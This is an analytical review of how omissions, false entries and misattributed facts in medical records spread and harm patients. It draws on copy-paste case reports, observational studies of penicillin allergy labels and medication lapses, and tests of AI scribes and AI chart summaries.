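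In *Copy and Paste*, Hersh (2007) comments on a case in which the false belief is easier to trace. A 77-year-old woman went into hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Years earlier she had had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The admitting intern wrote in the last line of the note that the patient would receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but never ordered it.

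A different team took over the next day, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note. The same note reappeared on four consecutive days, and two more senior doctors cosigned it. The woman went home without receiving a single dose of the drug. Two days later she was short of breath and returned to the hospital with a pulmonary embolism. The staff discovered the missed doses only then, when they checked the medication record from her first stay.

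The original line accurately stated what the intern intended, but by the third or fourth day a reader would have taken it to mean that treatment was already under way. This is a misattribution of status. The medication record was correct throughout, but nothing in the notes gave anyone a reason to open it. Heparin reduces the risk of clots but doesn't eliminate it, so she might have had the embolism anyway.

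### How each kind of error spreads

A false statement in a medical record is easy to copy, and each copy makes it more believable. If three doctors' notes list the same disease, they look like three separate opinions, even if two of the doctors pasted the entry from the first. Tsou and colleagues describe a patient whose chart listed a history of "PE", which doctors read as pulmonary embolism. The patient denied ever having had one. An emergency physician searched the chart and found that "PE" had originally stood for "physical exam". Someone had then listed it under medical history, and it had spread through the chart for years.

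A wrongly recorded "no" spreads in the same way. In another case from the review, a clinician recorded that an infant with a fever and a rash had no history of exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently travelled to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied the statement from visit to visit for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child survived with significant lasting damage. As with the false count of lymph nodes, the record gave later doctors no reason to check.

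Although an omission leaves no text to copy, it persists when clinicians base later notes on the incomplete note without going back to the patient or the test results. A later writer may also fill the gap with a false statement such as "no known allergies".

PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a chart that contained both an omission and a copied false statement. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. On day 6, a scan showed a little blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck, with no pressure on the cord. None of the doctors' progress notes mentioned it. From day 5 to day 10, those notes repeated the same examination, including the phrase "moves all extremities". The software had filled it in from an earlier note. On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team was aware. The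 doctors did not scan him again until day 13, when a large collection of blood was compressing the cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he still had almost complete paralysis below the lower neck.

The two errors probably reinforced each other. A doctor who knew about the blood would have had a reason to test the man's legs, and an accurate examination would have led someone to recheck the scan. The omission was easier to correct, because anyone who opened the scan report could have fixed it and no other note contradicted the report. To correct the examination, a reader had to notice that the nurse and the doctors disagreed and then decide whom to believe. Steinkamp and colleagues add that a false entry can become impossible to correct once there are many copies, because the software offers no way to mark information as wrong.

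Misattributed facts can lose the context that would expose them. If "mother had breast cancer" is pasted into the patient's own problem list as "breast cancer", the entry is false and gives no hint of its origin. Tsou and colleagues report such a case, in which insurers accused the patient of having withheld information. The other PSNet case concerns a 56-year-old man whose record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. Both operations were from the history of his wife, who often came to the clinic with him. A doctor new to the practice spotted the error, which any careful reader would have recognised. If the entry had instead been his wife's warfarin, like John's in the Ellis example, it would not have looked odd.

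Copying can also turn a sentence that was accurate when written into a misattribution. The phrase "postoperative day 2" appeared in one comatose patient's notes every day for five and a half weeks. A physician who relied on the notes told the family that the patient had just had surgery, and never regained their trust. Hersh would therefore let doctors copy verified past history, which doesn't change, but not recent findings such as those from a physical examination.

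The evidence for these differences comes from a few striking cases and from how copying works. Steinkamp and colleagues counted duplicate words without checking whether the text was true, and Singh and colleagues didn't sort the copying mistakes by type. The cases suggest that a commission error reaches more documents than an omission of similar importance and is harder to remove. In the formula for expected harm, this would raise the chance that someone acts on the error.

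### Note bloat

Copying can also make facts in the record harder to find. Note bloat is the build-up of repeated, outdated or irrelevant text until a reader struggles to find what matters. The median record in Pennsylvania was 4,285 words long. Steinkamp and colleagues calculate that a doctor seeing ten such patients in a day would have about 85 single-spaced pages to read across 691 notes, and roughly half of the text would be repeated.

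If a doctor stops reading a bloated chart before reaching the important line, the effect is the same as if the line had been left out. *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability of the hospital electronic medical record* quotes a hospital doctor who complained that it was "hard to find relevant clinical notes among the many". Singh and colleagues found that the clinician had failed to review earlier documentation in 29 of their 190 diagnostic errors (15.3%), while copying mistakes contributed to five. They don't say how many of the 29 clinicians were put off by the length of the chart, and some may have been in a hurry.

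Banning copying would not solve the problem. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that if clinicians stopped carrying facts forward, readers would have to search for them across many short notes. AI chart summaries could help, since software can read all 691 notes. But a summary that includes every detail to avoid omissions will recreate the bloat, and it would still get full marks on a test that checks only whether each fact appears somewhere in the text.

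### When AI reads what AI wrote

AI chart summaries draw on the same repetitive notes. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a safety check for medical summaries, examined the source notes for 500 hospital admissions and found that 19.9% of the sentences repeated something from earlier in the same admission. All but 16 of the admissions contained at least one repeat.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether errors in such notes reach the summary. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical care records that predates AI drafting. For each test, they chose a diagnosis that the record did not mention. A language model reworded one passage of one note, then produced a second version that also listed the diagnosis as a possibility nobody had ruled out. A different model, Gemma 4, summarised the hospital stay from each version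 of the record. They counted the error as having spread if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the second version but not the first.

Summaries repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, although the difference could be due to chance. Rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2% across the six models that Liu and colleagues tested. The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. The two models whose summaries scored highest for accuracy also repeated the added diagnosis most often, so models that keep more of the record may well keep more of its errors.

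The models were instructed to use only what the notes supported and to preserve any uncertainty. A summary that repeated the invented possibility therefore followed its instructions, and a reviewer who checked it against the notes would find support for that possibility. Standard quality scores, which compared the summaries with clinician-written ones, did not detect the problem either.

One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of these 14 had spread, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to needless tests or change the patient's treatment. These severity ratings came from one person, and no patient was involved. The seven in 14 can't be used as a rate of spread, because the researchers chose pairs so that half showed the effect.

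Liu and colleagues also tested note bloat by padding the records with AI-written summaries of earlier notes, text copied from those notes, or boilerplate. Another language model then scored the accuracy of summaries based on the padded records on a scale of 1 to 5. When padding made up half of the record, summaries scored 0.47 points lower with AI-written padding than with random copied snippets. The effect was modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs on the same record. Copied text and boilerplate made little difference, so repetition that tires a human reader may not affect a model much. When the researchers had a model reword copied notes without changing their content, the quality of the summaries barely changed, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries, not their style, caused the drop.

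The experiment used fairly small, openly available models rather than the strongest ones, the AI text was artificial, and each record was summarised only once. It also tested only added diagnoses, not errors such as a missing allergy or a spouse's drug listed as the patient's, so it can't show which kind of error spreads furthest.

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a commentary without data of its own, proposes research that could fill this gap. Studies would follow errors from the visit to the AI draft and the signed note, and then into later notes, referrals, handovers, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. At each step, researchers would check whether the information was complete and correct when someone reused it, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it affected care. Examples include a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next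 clinician doesn't know that it came up; a wrong dose that the next medication list repeats; and a plan that a later clinician follows without knowing the reason for it.

Such a study would measure the steps between a signed error and an injury, which tests of scribes leave out. It would be harder than a study of copy-paste. Steinkamp and colleagues could find copied text by matching runs of ten words, but AI summaries reword their sources, so researchers would have to match meanings. They would also need the AI drafts and, ideally, the recordings to tell the AI's errors from the clinician's.

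## Studies of treatment that followed a wrong or missing entry

A few research teams have examined how patients were treated after one kind of entry, or its absence, and sometimes how their health changed. These studies come closer to measuring harm than claims, complaints or counts of copied text can. The records were written by people, not AI systems. Most of the studies are observational, and only a few followed patients as far as an illness or a death.

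### Penicillin allergies that most patients don't have

Between 5% and 16% of patients have a penicillin allergy in their records, and most of these entries are wrong. *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* (Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which about 95% of people who reported the allergy could take penicillin safely when allergists tested them. Some entries are wrong because a doctor mistook a viral rash for a reaction to the drug, or because someone listed a side effect, such as a headache, as an allergy. Others were once correct, but 80% of people with an immediate allergy to penicillin lose it within ten years, while the entry stays in their records.

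Blumenthal and colleagues used British general practice records from 1995 to 2015 to study how a penicillin allergy entry affects patients. They identified 64,141 adults whose doctor had recorded a penicillin allergy for the first time, and matched them by age, sex and date with 237,258 adults who had recently been prescribed penicillin and had no such entry. They followed both groups for about six years and counted new cases of two infections that broad-spectrum antibiotics encourage: MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists standard antibiotics, and *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea.

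After adjustment for other illnesses, earlier antibiotic use, hospital admissions and many other factors, patients with the allergy entry developed MRSA at 1.69 times the rate of patients without it, and *C. difficile* at 1.26 times the rate. Both infections are rare, so the absolute increases were small, at 49 extra cases of MRSA and 27 of *C. difficile* per 100,000 patients per year. Over six years, that is roughly three extra cases of MRSA and one or two of *C. difficile* per 1,000 patients with the entry. Some patients counted as MRSA cases may have carried the bacterium without being ill.

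Doctors act on the penicillin allergy entry. Patients who had it received penicillins less than a third as often as patients without it, and received macrolides and clindamycin, two of the usual substitutes, about four times as often. A statistical analysis attributed 55% of the extra MRSA and 35% of the extra *C. difficile* to substitute antibiotics. The remainder may come from drugs given in hospitals, which the data didn't include, or from differences between the groups that the adjustment missed. For instance, patients with the entry had taken slightly more antibiotics in the previous year and may have been more prone to infection. *A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* reports that 11 of 13 studies linked these entries to MRSA, but their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

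Blumenthal and colleagues didn't test their patients, so their study included some patients with real allergies. Avoiding penicillin led to the extra infections, and it protects only patients whose allergy is real. Testing could remove most of the false entries. It takes less than three hours and cost about $220 in 2016, yet fewer than one in 1,000 patients with a penicillin allergy entry have it done. Copying can also carry an old entry into new notes.

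Most false allergy entries accurately record what a patient or an earlier doctor believed. If Margaret Ellis had wrongly told her doctor that she was allergic to penicillin, a scribe that wrote this down would have made no error. So the British figures are evidence of the effects of false allergy entries, but not of how often scribes create them. A scribe would come closest to this error by turning "penicillin gave me a headache" into "allergic to penicillin", which is a misattribution of status.

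The 95% figure also makes it harder to judge the harm from a missing allergy. If most such entries are false, a draft that leaves one out will usually have removed a mistake by accident, and the patient may be slightly better off. In the remaining cases, the next dose could be fatal. Details of the reaction help to tell these patients apart, since a swollen throat like Margaret's is far more worrying than a headache. A note that lists the allergy without describing the reaction loses that information.

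### Long-term drugs that lapse after a hospital stay

The largest study of missing treatment is *Association of ICU or Hospital Admission With Unintentional Discontinuation of Medications* (Bell, Brener and colleagues, 2011). (This is Chaim Bell, not the Bell whose team surveyed patients about their notes.) The study covered 396,380 people aged 66 or over in Ontario between 1997 and 2009 who had been taking at least one of five groups of long-term drugs. It compared 187,912 who went into hospital with 208,468 who didn't, and counted a drug as stopped if the patient did not renew the prescription within 90 days of discharge. MDedge's *Chronic Disease* gives the rates for each group of drugs.

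| Drug group | Stopped after a hospital stay | Stopped without a hospital stay | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs against blood clots | 19.4% | 11.8% | 7.6 |
| Stomach acid suppressors | 12.9% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Statins | 13.6% | 10.7% | 2.9 |
| Inhalers | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| Levothyroxine (thyroid hormone) | 12.3% | 11.0% | 1.3 |

Many people stop taking long-term drugs without being hospitalized. The gap between hospitalized patients and others was widest for anti-clotting drugs, but even for these, more than half of the lapses after a hospital stay would probably have happened anyway. Lapses were more common among patients who had been in intensive care, 22.8% of whom stopped their anti-clotting drugs.

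Bell, Brener and colleagues also found that stopping a statin was associated with 7% higher odds of dying, visiting an emergency department or needing an urgent hospital admission over the following year. For anti-clotting drugs, the odds were 10% higher. The reasons for stopping could easily explain increases this small. Doctors withdraw anti-clotting drugs from patients who bleed and statins from patients near the end of life, and these patients are more likely to die whatever they take.

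The researchers tried to exclude intentional stops. According to MDedge, they left out patients who had developed a complication or had another clear reason to stop a medication. *Risks of ICU Admission Include Unintentional Discontinuation of Medications* (Hoffman, 2011) adds that they required a year of continuous use, allowed for leftover tablets and didn't count a switch within the same drug class as a stop. Hoffman still thinks some of the stops may have been intentional.

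The study has a larger limitation for judging records: it used prescription and hospital databases, which don't contain the notes, so it couldn't show how many lapses followed a missing entry. Earlier research suggests that lapses can also occur when doctors deliberately pause a drug during a critical illness and nobody restarts it. The discharge summary might then list the patient's current drugs correctly but omit the instruction to resume the paused one.

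Redmond, McDowell and colleagues (2019) did have the discharge summaries for *Unintended discontinuation of medication following hospitalisation*, and their results are more reassuring. They followed 20,488 patients aged 65 or over in 44 Irish general practices. A hospital stay made no clear difference to whether patients stopped taking lipid-lowering or anti-clotting drugs. Patients on inhalers or thyroid drugs were less likely to stop them after a hospital stay than without one. Patients had 30% higher odds of stopping antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin after a hospital stay. This is the only result that resembles Ontario's, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance and advise caution.

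Fewer than half of the Irish summaries listed the long-term drug in question. Inhalers left out of a summary were missing from the family doctor's prescribing record six months later in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.7% when the summary listed them. For lipid-lowering drugs, the figures were 10.4% and 8.2%. The differences for the other two groups of drugs could be due to chance.

So at least 85% of the omitted drugs were still on the family doctor's record six months later. The doctor already had a list, and the hospital's omission usually didn't change it. The same omission would presumably do more harm in a letter to a doctor who had never met the patient. The study didn't capture the separate discharge prescriptions that hospitals may issue. Patients who pay privately can take these straight to a pharmacy, so some of them only appeared to have stopped their drugs. The researchers also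 excluded patients who had died or had no later consultation, and they didn't measure anyone's health.

*Unintentional Discontinuation of Chronic Medications for Seniors in Nursing Homes* followed 113,088 residents of Ontario nursing homes who went into hospital and came back. The share of those on thyroid hormone who were no longer receiving it a week after their return fell from 23.9% in 2003–2004 to 4.0% in 2011–2012. The rate for statins fell from 26.4% to 10.6%. Hospitals and nursing homes paid more attention to checking drug lists at transfers over the same years, but the decline doesn't prove that this was the cause. It suggests that the older Ontario figures are a poor guide to what an omission leads to now.

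Drugs can also continue when they should have stopped. *Medication-related problems in critical care survivors*, a systematic review, found that up to a quarter of these patients had a long-term drug stopped unintentionally, while many others stayed on drugs that doctors had prescribed only for the emergency. A summary can cause the second problem by listing a five-day sedative among the regular medicines without an end date, which is another misattribution of status.

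### What discharge summaries leave out

AHRQ PSNet summarises research on more than 2,600 patients from two hospital services. Nearly 40% went home with a laboratory or imaging result outstanding, and 9% of these tests required action. The hospital doctors were often unaware of the outstanding tests and so could not have included them in the discharge summary.

Discharge summaries rarely mention tests whose results are still pending. In a random sample of 668 patients who left two large American teaching hospitals with results pending, the summaries mentioned only 16% of 2,927 such tests, and three-quarters of the summaries mentioned none. *Pending Laboratory Tests and the Hospital Discharge Summary* reports that, among 181 stroke, hip fracture and cancer patients who moved to nursing or rehabilitation facilities with laboratory results pending, only 20 had a summary that documented them.

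About one outstanding result in 13 would need action and go unmentioned if the figures from these different hospitals applied to a single hospital and doctors mentioned important tests no more often than trivial ones. These omissions wouldn't necessarily injure patients, because the hospital may phone the patient or the family doctor may repeat the test.

Discharge summaries also omit instructions. After a stroke, a speech and language therapist often checks whether the patient can swallow safely and may recommend thickened drinks, crushed tablets or sitting upright at meals, so that food and liquid don't enter the lungs and cause pneumonia. Among 187 stroke and hip fracture patients whom one American hospital sent to nursing or rehabilitation facilities, 45% had discharge summaries that omitted all of the therapist's recommendations, and another 42% had summaries that omitted some. Additions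 were much rarer. For example, 20 summaries included a soft or pureed diet that wasn't in the therapist's last note. In *The Unseen Struggle*, an audit of hospital patients with Parkinson's disease, only 3 of 45 discharge summaries contained swallowing recommendations.

Neither group of researchers recorded how many of these patients developed pneumonia. *Dysphagia Care Processes on Acute Stroke Wards* describes two cases that suggest how the harm could begin. During a kitchen assessment, staff gave one patient a drink that went against the recommendations, and the hospital logged it as an incident. Another patient moved between wards within a day of admission, and nobody updated the electronic whiteboard to show that a therapist had assessed their swallowing and set restrictions.

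One study of discharge summaries measured outcomes for 1,130 Medicare patients who left two Midwestern hospitals for nursing or rehabilitation facilities after a stroke or hip fracture between 2003 and 2008. About 17% of the summaries didn't name any doctor, specialty or clinic for follow-up care. Of the patients with these summaries, 20.7% died or were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 15.7% of the others. After adjustment for age, illness and length of stay, their odds of death or rehospitalization were 1.51 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.07 to 2.12.

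This is about the closest the research comes to linking harm to a particular missing line, but the omission may not have caused the harm. A rushed or disorganised discharge could produce both a thin summary and a bad outcome. Or perhaps nobody had arranged any follow-up, in which case the summary was accurate and the failure was in the care. Adding a clinic's name would then have been a fabrication, and would have hidden the lack of follow-up from the nursing facility.

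### Wrong drugs and a husband's pill bottle

Hospital admission orders allow a better comparison of missing and wrong entries, because the same doctors can make both kinds of error in them. *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission* (Cornish, Knowles and colleagues, 2005) studied 151 patients who took at least four regular prescription drugs and were admitted to a Toronto teaching hospital over three months in 2003. A pharmacist or trained student interviewed each patient or a carer, checked the pill bottles or the community pharmacy's list where possible, and compared the findings with the admission orders. The ward team then said which differences were intentional.

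Eighty-one patients (53.6%) had at least one unintended difference. Three physicians rated how much harm each of the 140 errors could do.

| Error in the admission orders | Number | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug left out | 65 | 18 (27.7%) | 3 (4.6%) |
| Wrong dose | 35 | 13 (37.1%) | 0 |
| Wrong frequency | 24 | 8 (33.3%) | 1 (4.2%) |
| Wrong drug | 16 | 7 (43.8%) | 4 (25.0%) |

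Omissions were the most common error and accounted for 21 of the 54 errors rated moderate or severe, more than any other type. But a wrong drug was about twice as likely as an omission to be rated moderate or severe (11 of 16, compared with 21 of 65). Draper and colleagues found much the same pattern when they tested AI scribes two decades later.

The Toronto figures are severity ratings, and they are uncertain. The physicians' independent ratings agreed only modestly before they discussed their differences, and only eight errors were rated severe. Because the researchers told the ward teams about each error so that they could correct it, the study couldn't show what would have happened if the teams hadn't been told. Most of the patients were old, with a mean age of 77, and took many drugs.

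Cornish and colleagues describe all eight severe errors, so they can be sorted by the definitions used here. Three of the four wrong drugs were probably misattributions. One woman kept her potassium tablets in a bottle labeled with her husband's name and the instructions for his anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the hospital ordered the painkiller for her instead of the potassium. It ordered a heart rhythm drug for a stroke patient who had stopped taking it several months earlier. It also ordered ramipril, which lowers blood pressure, for a patient with a bleeding gut because an old volume of the chart contained incorrect information. The fourth wrong drug was diazepam, ordered nightly for a patient with dementia whose family had never known them to take it.

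A doctor who went back to the bottle or the old chart to check would have found support for the wrong order.

In two of the three severe omissions, the patient was in hospital for bleeding in the gut and had been taking diclofenac, a painkiller that can cause such bleeding. The danger was that both patients kept taking their own supply on the ward, because the doctors didn't know about it and couldn't tell them to stop. In the third, more typical omission, a confused patient's regular steroid was missing from the orders.

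The husband's bottle is the only clear mix-up between two people among the eight errors. Cornish and colleagues didn't count such mix-ups separately, and their wrong-drug category doesn't distinguish a spouse's drug from one the patient used to take. An entry that belongs to another patient may well be the most serious misattribution, because a whole diagnosis or plan can be wrong and still make sense. The evidence is a handful of cases, including this one and a man's chart that listed his wife's hysterectomy as his own, plus complaints from patients who found someone else's results in their notes. A rate of harm can't be calculated from these reports.

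### Entries that steer attention

An entry can change a patient's care even when it is true. Ly and colleagues (2023) studied emergency patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung, which needs different treatment. Doctors tested for a clot less often and took longer to do it when heart failure was mentioned in the triage note, which staff write before the doctor sees the patient.

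*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes this sort of effect as anchoring, in which people start from an early piece of information and don't adjust enough when they learn more. The evidence from real emergency departments could also be explained by differences between the patients. Those whose triage notes mentioned heart failure may have looked more like typical heart failure cases, so testing fewer of them for clots could have been reasonable.

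Randomised experiments avoid that problem. *Words Matter*, a paper about a workshop on biased language, summarises a 2018 experiment in which Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned medical students and trainee doctors to read different descriptions of a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes episodes of severe pain. Those who read a description in biased language thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. In another experiment, mental health professionals who read about a "substance abuser" were more inclined to recommend punitive measures than those who read about a "substance user".

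Readers were randomly assigned to a version, so the wording must have caused the difference, at least in these written cases. But the patients were fictional, and a doctor treating a real patient would also see the person in pain. The experiments measured treatment decisions and attitudes, so any harm can only be inferred.

Estimates of how often medical records contain stigmatising language vary widely, probably in large part because studies define it differently. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a deliberately short list of words and phrases and found such language about diabetes, drug use or chronic pain in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a newer study that put the share at 42.8% to 59.1%, depending on the type of note.

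A scribe could create such an entry without getting a fact wrong. If a patient with sickle cell disease says the pain is ten out of ten, a draft might read "reports 10/10 pain" or "claims 10/10 pain". Both versions pass a check for omissions and false statements. A chart summary that opens with a patient's heart failure may steer the next doctor in the same way as the triage note, even if every line is accurate.

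### Why the effects can't be ranked

Omissions mostly endanger patients by stopping or delaying care, as when a drug lapses, a result goes unread, or a nurse doesn't know to thicken a drink. False entries trigger treatment, as with the husband's painkiller, or block it, as with penicillin. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, two patients kept taking diclofenac, and a missing allergy can lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that injures the patient.

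The difference affects which safeguards can help. A wrong prescription usually has to pass a pharmacist, a nurse or the patient before it does any damage, but when nobody orders a treatment, they have no order to question. Stopping a drug often causes harm slowly, which leaves time to notice the mistake, whereas a tenfold dose of insulin, like the one Sharron Juno received, does not. In the Ontario nursing homes, fewer residents were without their drugs 30 days after discharge than after 7, so some of the lapses had evidently ended by then.

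The effect sizes don't show which kind of error is worst because they don't measure the same thing. A penicillin allergy entry raised the rate of MRSA by 69%, while a discharge summary that named no follow-up clinician was associated with 51% higher odds of death or readmission. The order reverses in absolute terms. The allergy entry added about one case of MRSA per 2,000 patients a year, and the patients without a named clinician had 50 more deaths or readmissions per 1,000 within a month. However, readmission has many causes and is often unavoidable, and the month after a stroke is dangerous for any patient.

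The comparisons also dilute the effect of a bad record to different degrees. Blumenthal and colleagues compared people who had the entry with people who didn't. Bell, Brener and colleagues compared people who had been in hospital with people who hadn't, and many of the hospital patients must have had good records. The effect on patients whose records were wrong would be much larger than the average if bad records caused all of the extra lapses, but could be close to zero if the lapses had other causes. Researchers would need the notes themselves to tell which is true, because adjusting for age or illness isn't enough.

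Researchers study allergies, anticoagulants and swallowing advice because they expect errors in them to be dangerous, so their results can't be applied to omissions or false entries in general. These studies can instead support a judgement about narrow groups of content, such as a current drug missing from a letter to a new doctor, or a stopped drug listed as active.

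## Tests of AI scribes on recorded and scripted consultations

To find out which errors AI scribes make, researchers test them on consultations whose content is already known. Actors or researchers perform a scripted visit, or someone plays a recording, and the scribe drafts a note. Reviewers then compare the draft with the script or transcript, which in principle lets them find every error. After an ordinary clinic visit, the draft may be the only account of what people said, so nobody can tell what it left out.

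These tests end when the scribe produces the draft. No clinician signs it under time pressure, and no other doctor prescribes from it. The tests therefore measure only the number of errors, the first factor in the formula for expected harm, though some also rate severity.

### Early counts

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) tested a general chatbot rather than a commercial scribe. Trained actors played the patients in 14 simulated visits, and two clinical experts listed the facts each note should contain. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 each transcript three times, with a one-line request for a note. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86.3% of the errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts.

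Notes on the same visit often disagreed. Only 53% of the facts appeared correctly in all three versions, and nearly 30% were right in just one or two. In the pneumonia case, the model once left out the doctor's recommendation to admit the patient to hospital and once, presumably in another version, wrote that the doctor would decide about admission later. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since models have improved and commercial scribes use much more detailed instructions.

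Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a trainee doctor read the physician's. The trainee then looked for errors in the draft. Two trainees read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The trainees found 127 errors in 31 of the drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft across all 44.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
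|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 (83%) | 33 (54%) |
| Addition | 3 (4%) | 7 (11%) |
| Wrong output | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 (6%) | 15 (25%) |
| All errors | 66 | 61 |

The two products had almost the same total number of errors, but Product B left out fewer facts and made nearly twice as many additions and wrong statements (13, compared with 7). This may reflect a trade-off between writing too little and writing too much, though 22 drafts per product are too few to be sure. Biro and colleagues didn't rate the severity of the errors, so their counts can't show which product was more dangerous.

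The ChatGPT-4 notes had about eight times as many errors as the commercial drafts, but the two teams also looked for errors differently. Kernberg and colleagues' raters checked each note against a list of expected facts, which makes omissions easy to find. Biro and colleagues' trainees had to notice unaided when a draft left out something they had just read aloud.

### Major fabrications and major omissions

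*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with severity ratings. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and they started with instructions from its product. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, reusing a small set of mock consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the notes.

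Fifty doctors checked the notes. Two of them compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
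| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The percentages in the second row make omissions look only a little more than twice as common because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and the transcripts contained almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

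A single hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 3.4 times as many major errors. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which may be true of individual errors. If major errors of both kinds did equal damage when they reached a patient, hallucinations would do more total harm only if a major hallucination was more than 3.4 times as likely as a major omission to reach one, which the test did not measure.

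The doctors classed 43% of the hallucinations as fabrications and 30% as negations, in which the note denied something that was true. In 17%, the note mixed up unrelated topics, the closest category to misattribution, and in 10% it gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where a colleague may follow them as instructions. Over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and 35% concerned past history, including drugs and allergies. Only 10% concerned explanations and plans.

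The pooled totals also combine results from good and bad instructions. When GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. One of the two best sets of instructions produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. One experiment used clinician-written notes, and another gave the model a deliberately flawed note to repair. The ratio of 3.4 therefore describes this collection of experiments rather than AI scribes in general.

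The instructions that eliminated major omissions required the model to record every important negative finding, to always document whether the patient had drug allergies, and to write "not mentioned" when the transcript didn't include the information. Without that last instruction, a model required to document allergies could write "no known allergies" when the subject never came up, replacing an omission with a more dangerous error.

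Most of the serious errors in Draper and colleagues' British test of seven scribes were also omissions, though by a smaller margin. Drafts seemed to contain more errors when the diagnosis was uncertain. Drafts of a visit about a rash, which ended with plans for further tests, had a median of five errors, compared with zero for a visit about headaches in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan.

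Each product wrote notes of similar length whether the visit lasted five minutes or eleven. This might cause it to omit facts from longer visits, although longer notes didn't contain significantly fewer errors. In a visit about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician hadn't proposed, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. That guess is medically reasonable, so it would be easy to overlook.

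### A census of three scribes in 2026

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested more recent software, running three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026, and obtaining 565 notes. About 70% of the consultations came from public collections of mock visits in Britain and the United States, and the researchers wrote the rest. All four researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if buyers take such tests seriously.

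AI models did most of the checking. One model searched every note 12 times, once for each of 11 kinds of error and once for any others. It proposed 13,678 errors and dropped more than half as unimportant. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed, which left 618.

The 618 findings were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. More than one search could find the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the research team checked 21 of the findings and confirmed 20, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample.

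| Largest groups of errors | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex of the patient | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" or similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |

None of the scribes had access to a patient record. Hospital software would usually have the patient's name and the date of the visit, so some of these errors wouldn't occur there. Even when invented identities and dates aren't counted, 24.8% of the notes contained an error.

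The scribes recorded some drugs, doses and allergies incorrectly. One scribe halved the maximum dose of paracetamol. Another replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and recorded the skin cream Cetraben as the antihistamine cetirizine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin quickly when they suspect a heart attack, so the invented allergy could delay urgent treatment.

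All 53 findings about missing diagnoses came from one product. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice and not the diagnosis. The same thing happened with both note templates the researchers used, so the cause is probably the product's format. A vendor could perhaps fix this kind of omission for every patient at once, unlike a misheard drug name.

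Two of the products recorded a thumb splint as applied, although the doctor had suggested it, then immediately apologised and chosen a wrist brace instead. Fox and colleagues couldn't place this error in any published category. Under the definitions used here it is a misattribution of status, and the doctor would remember mentioning the splint.

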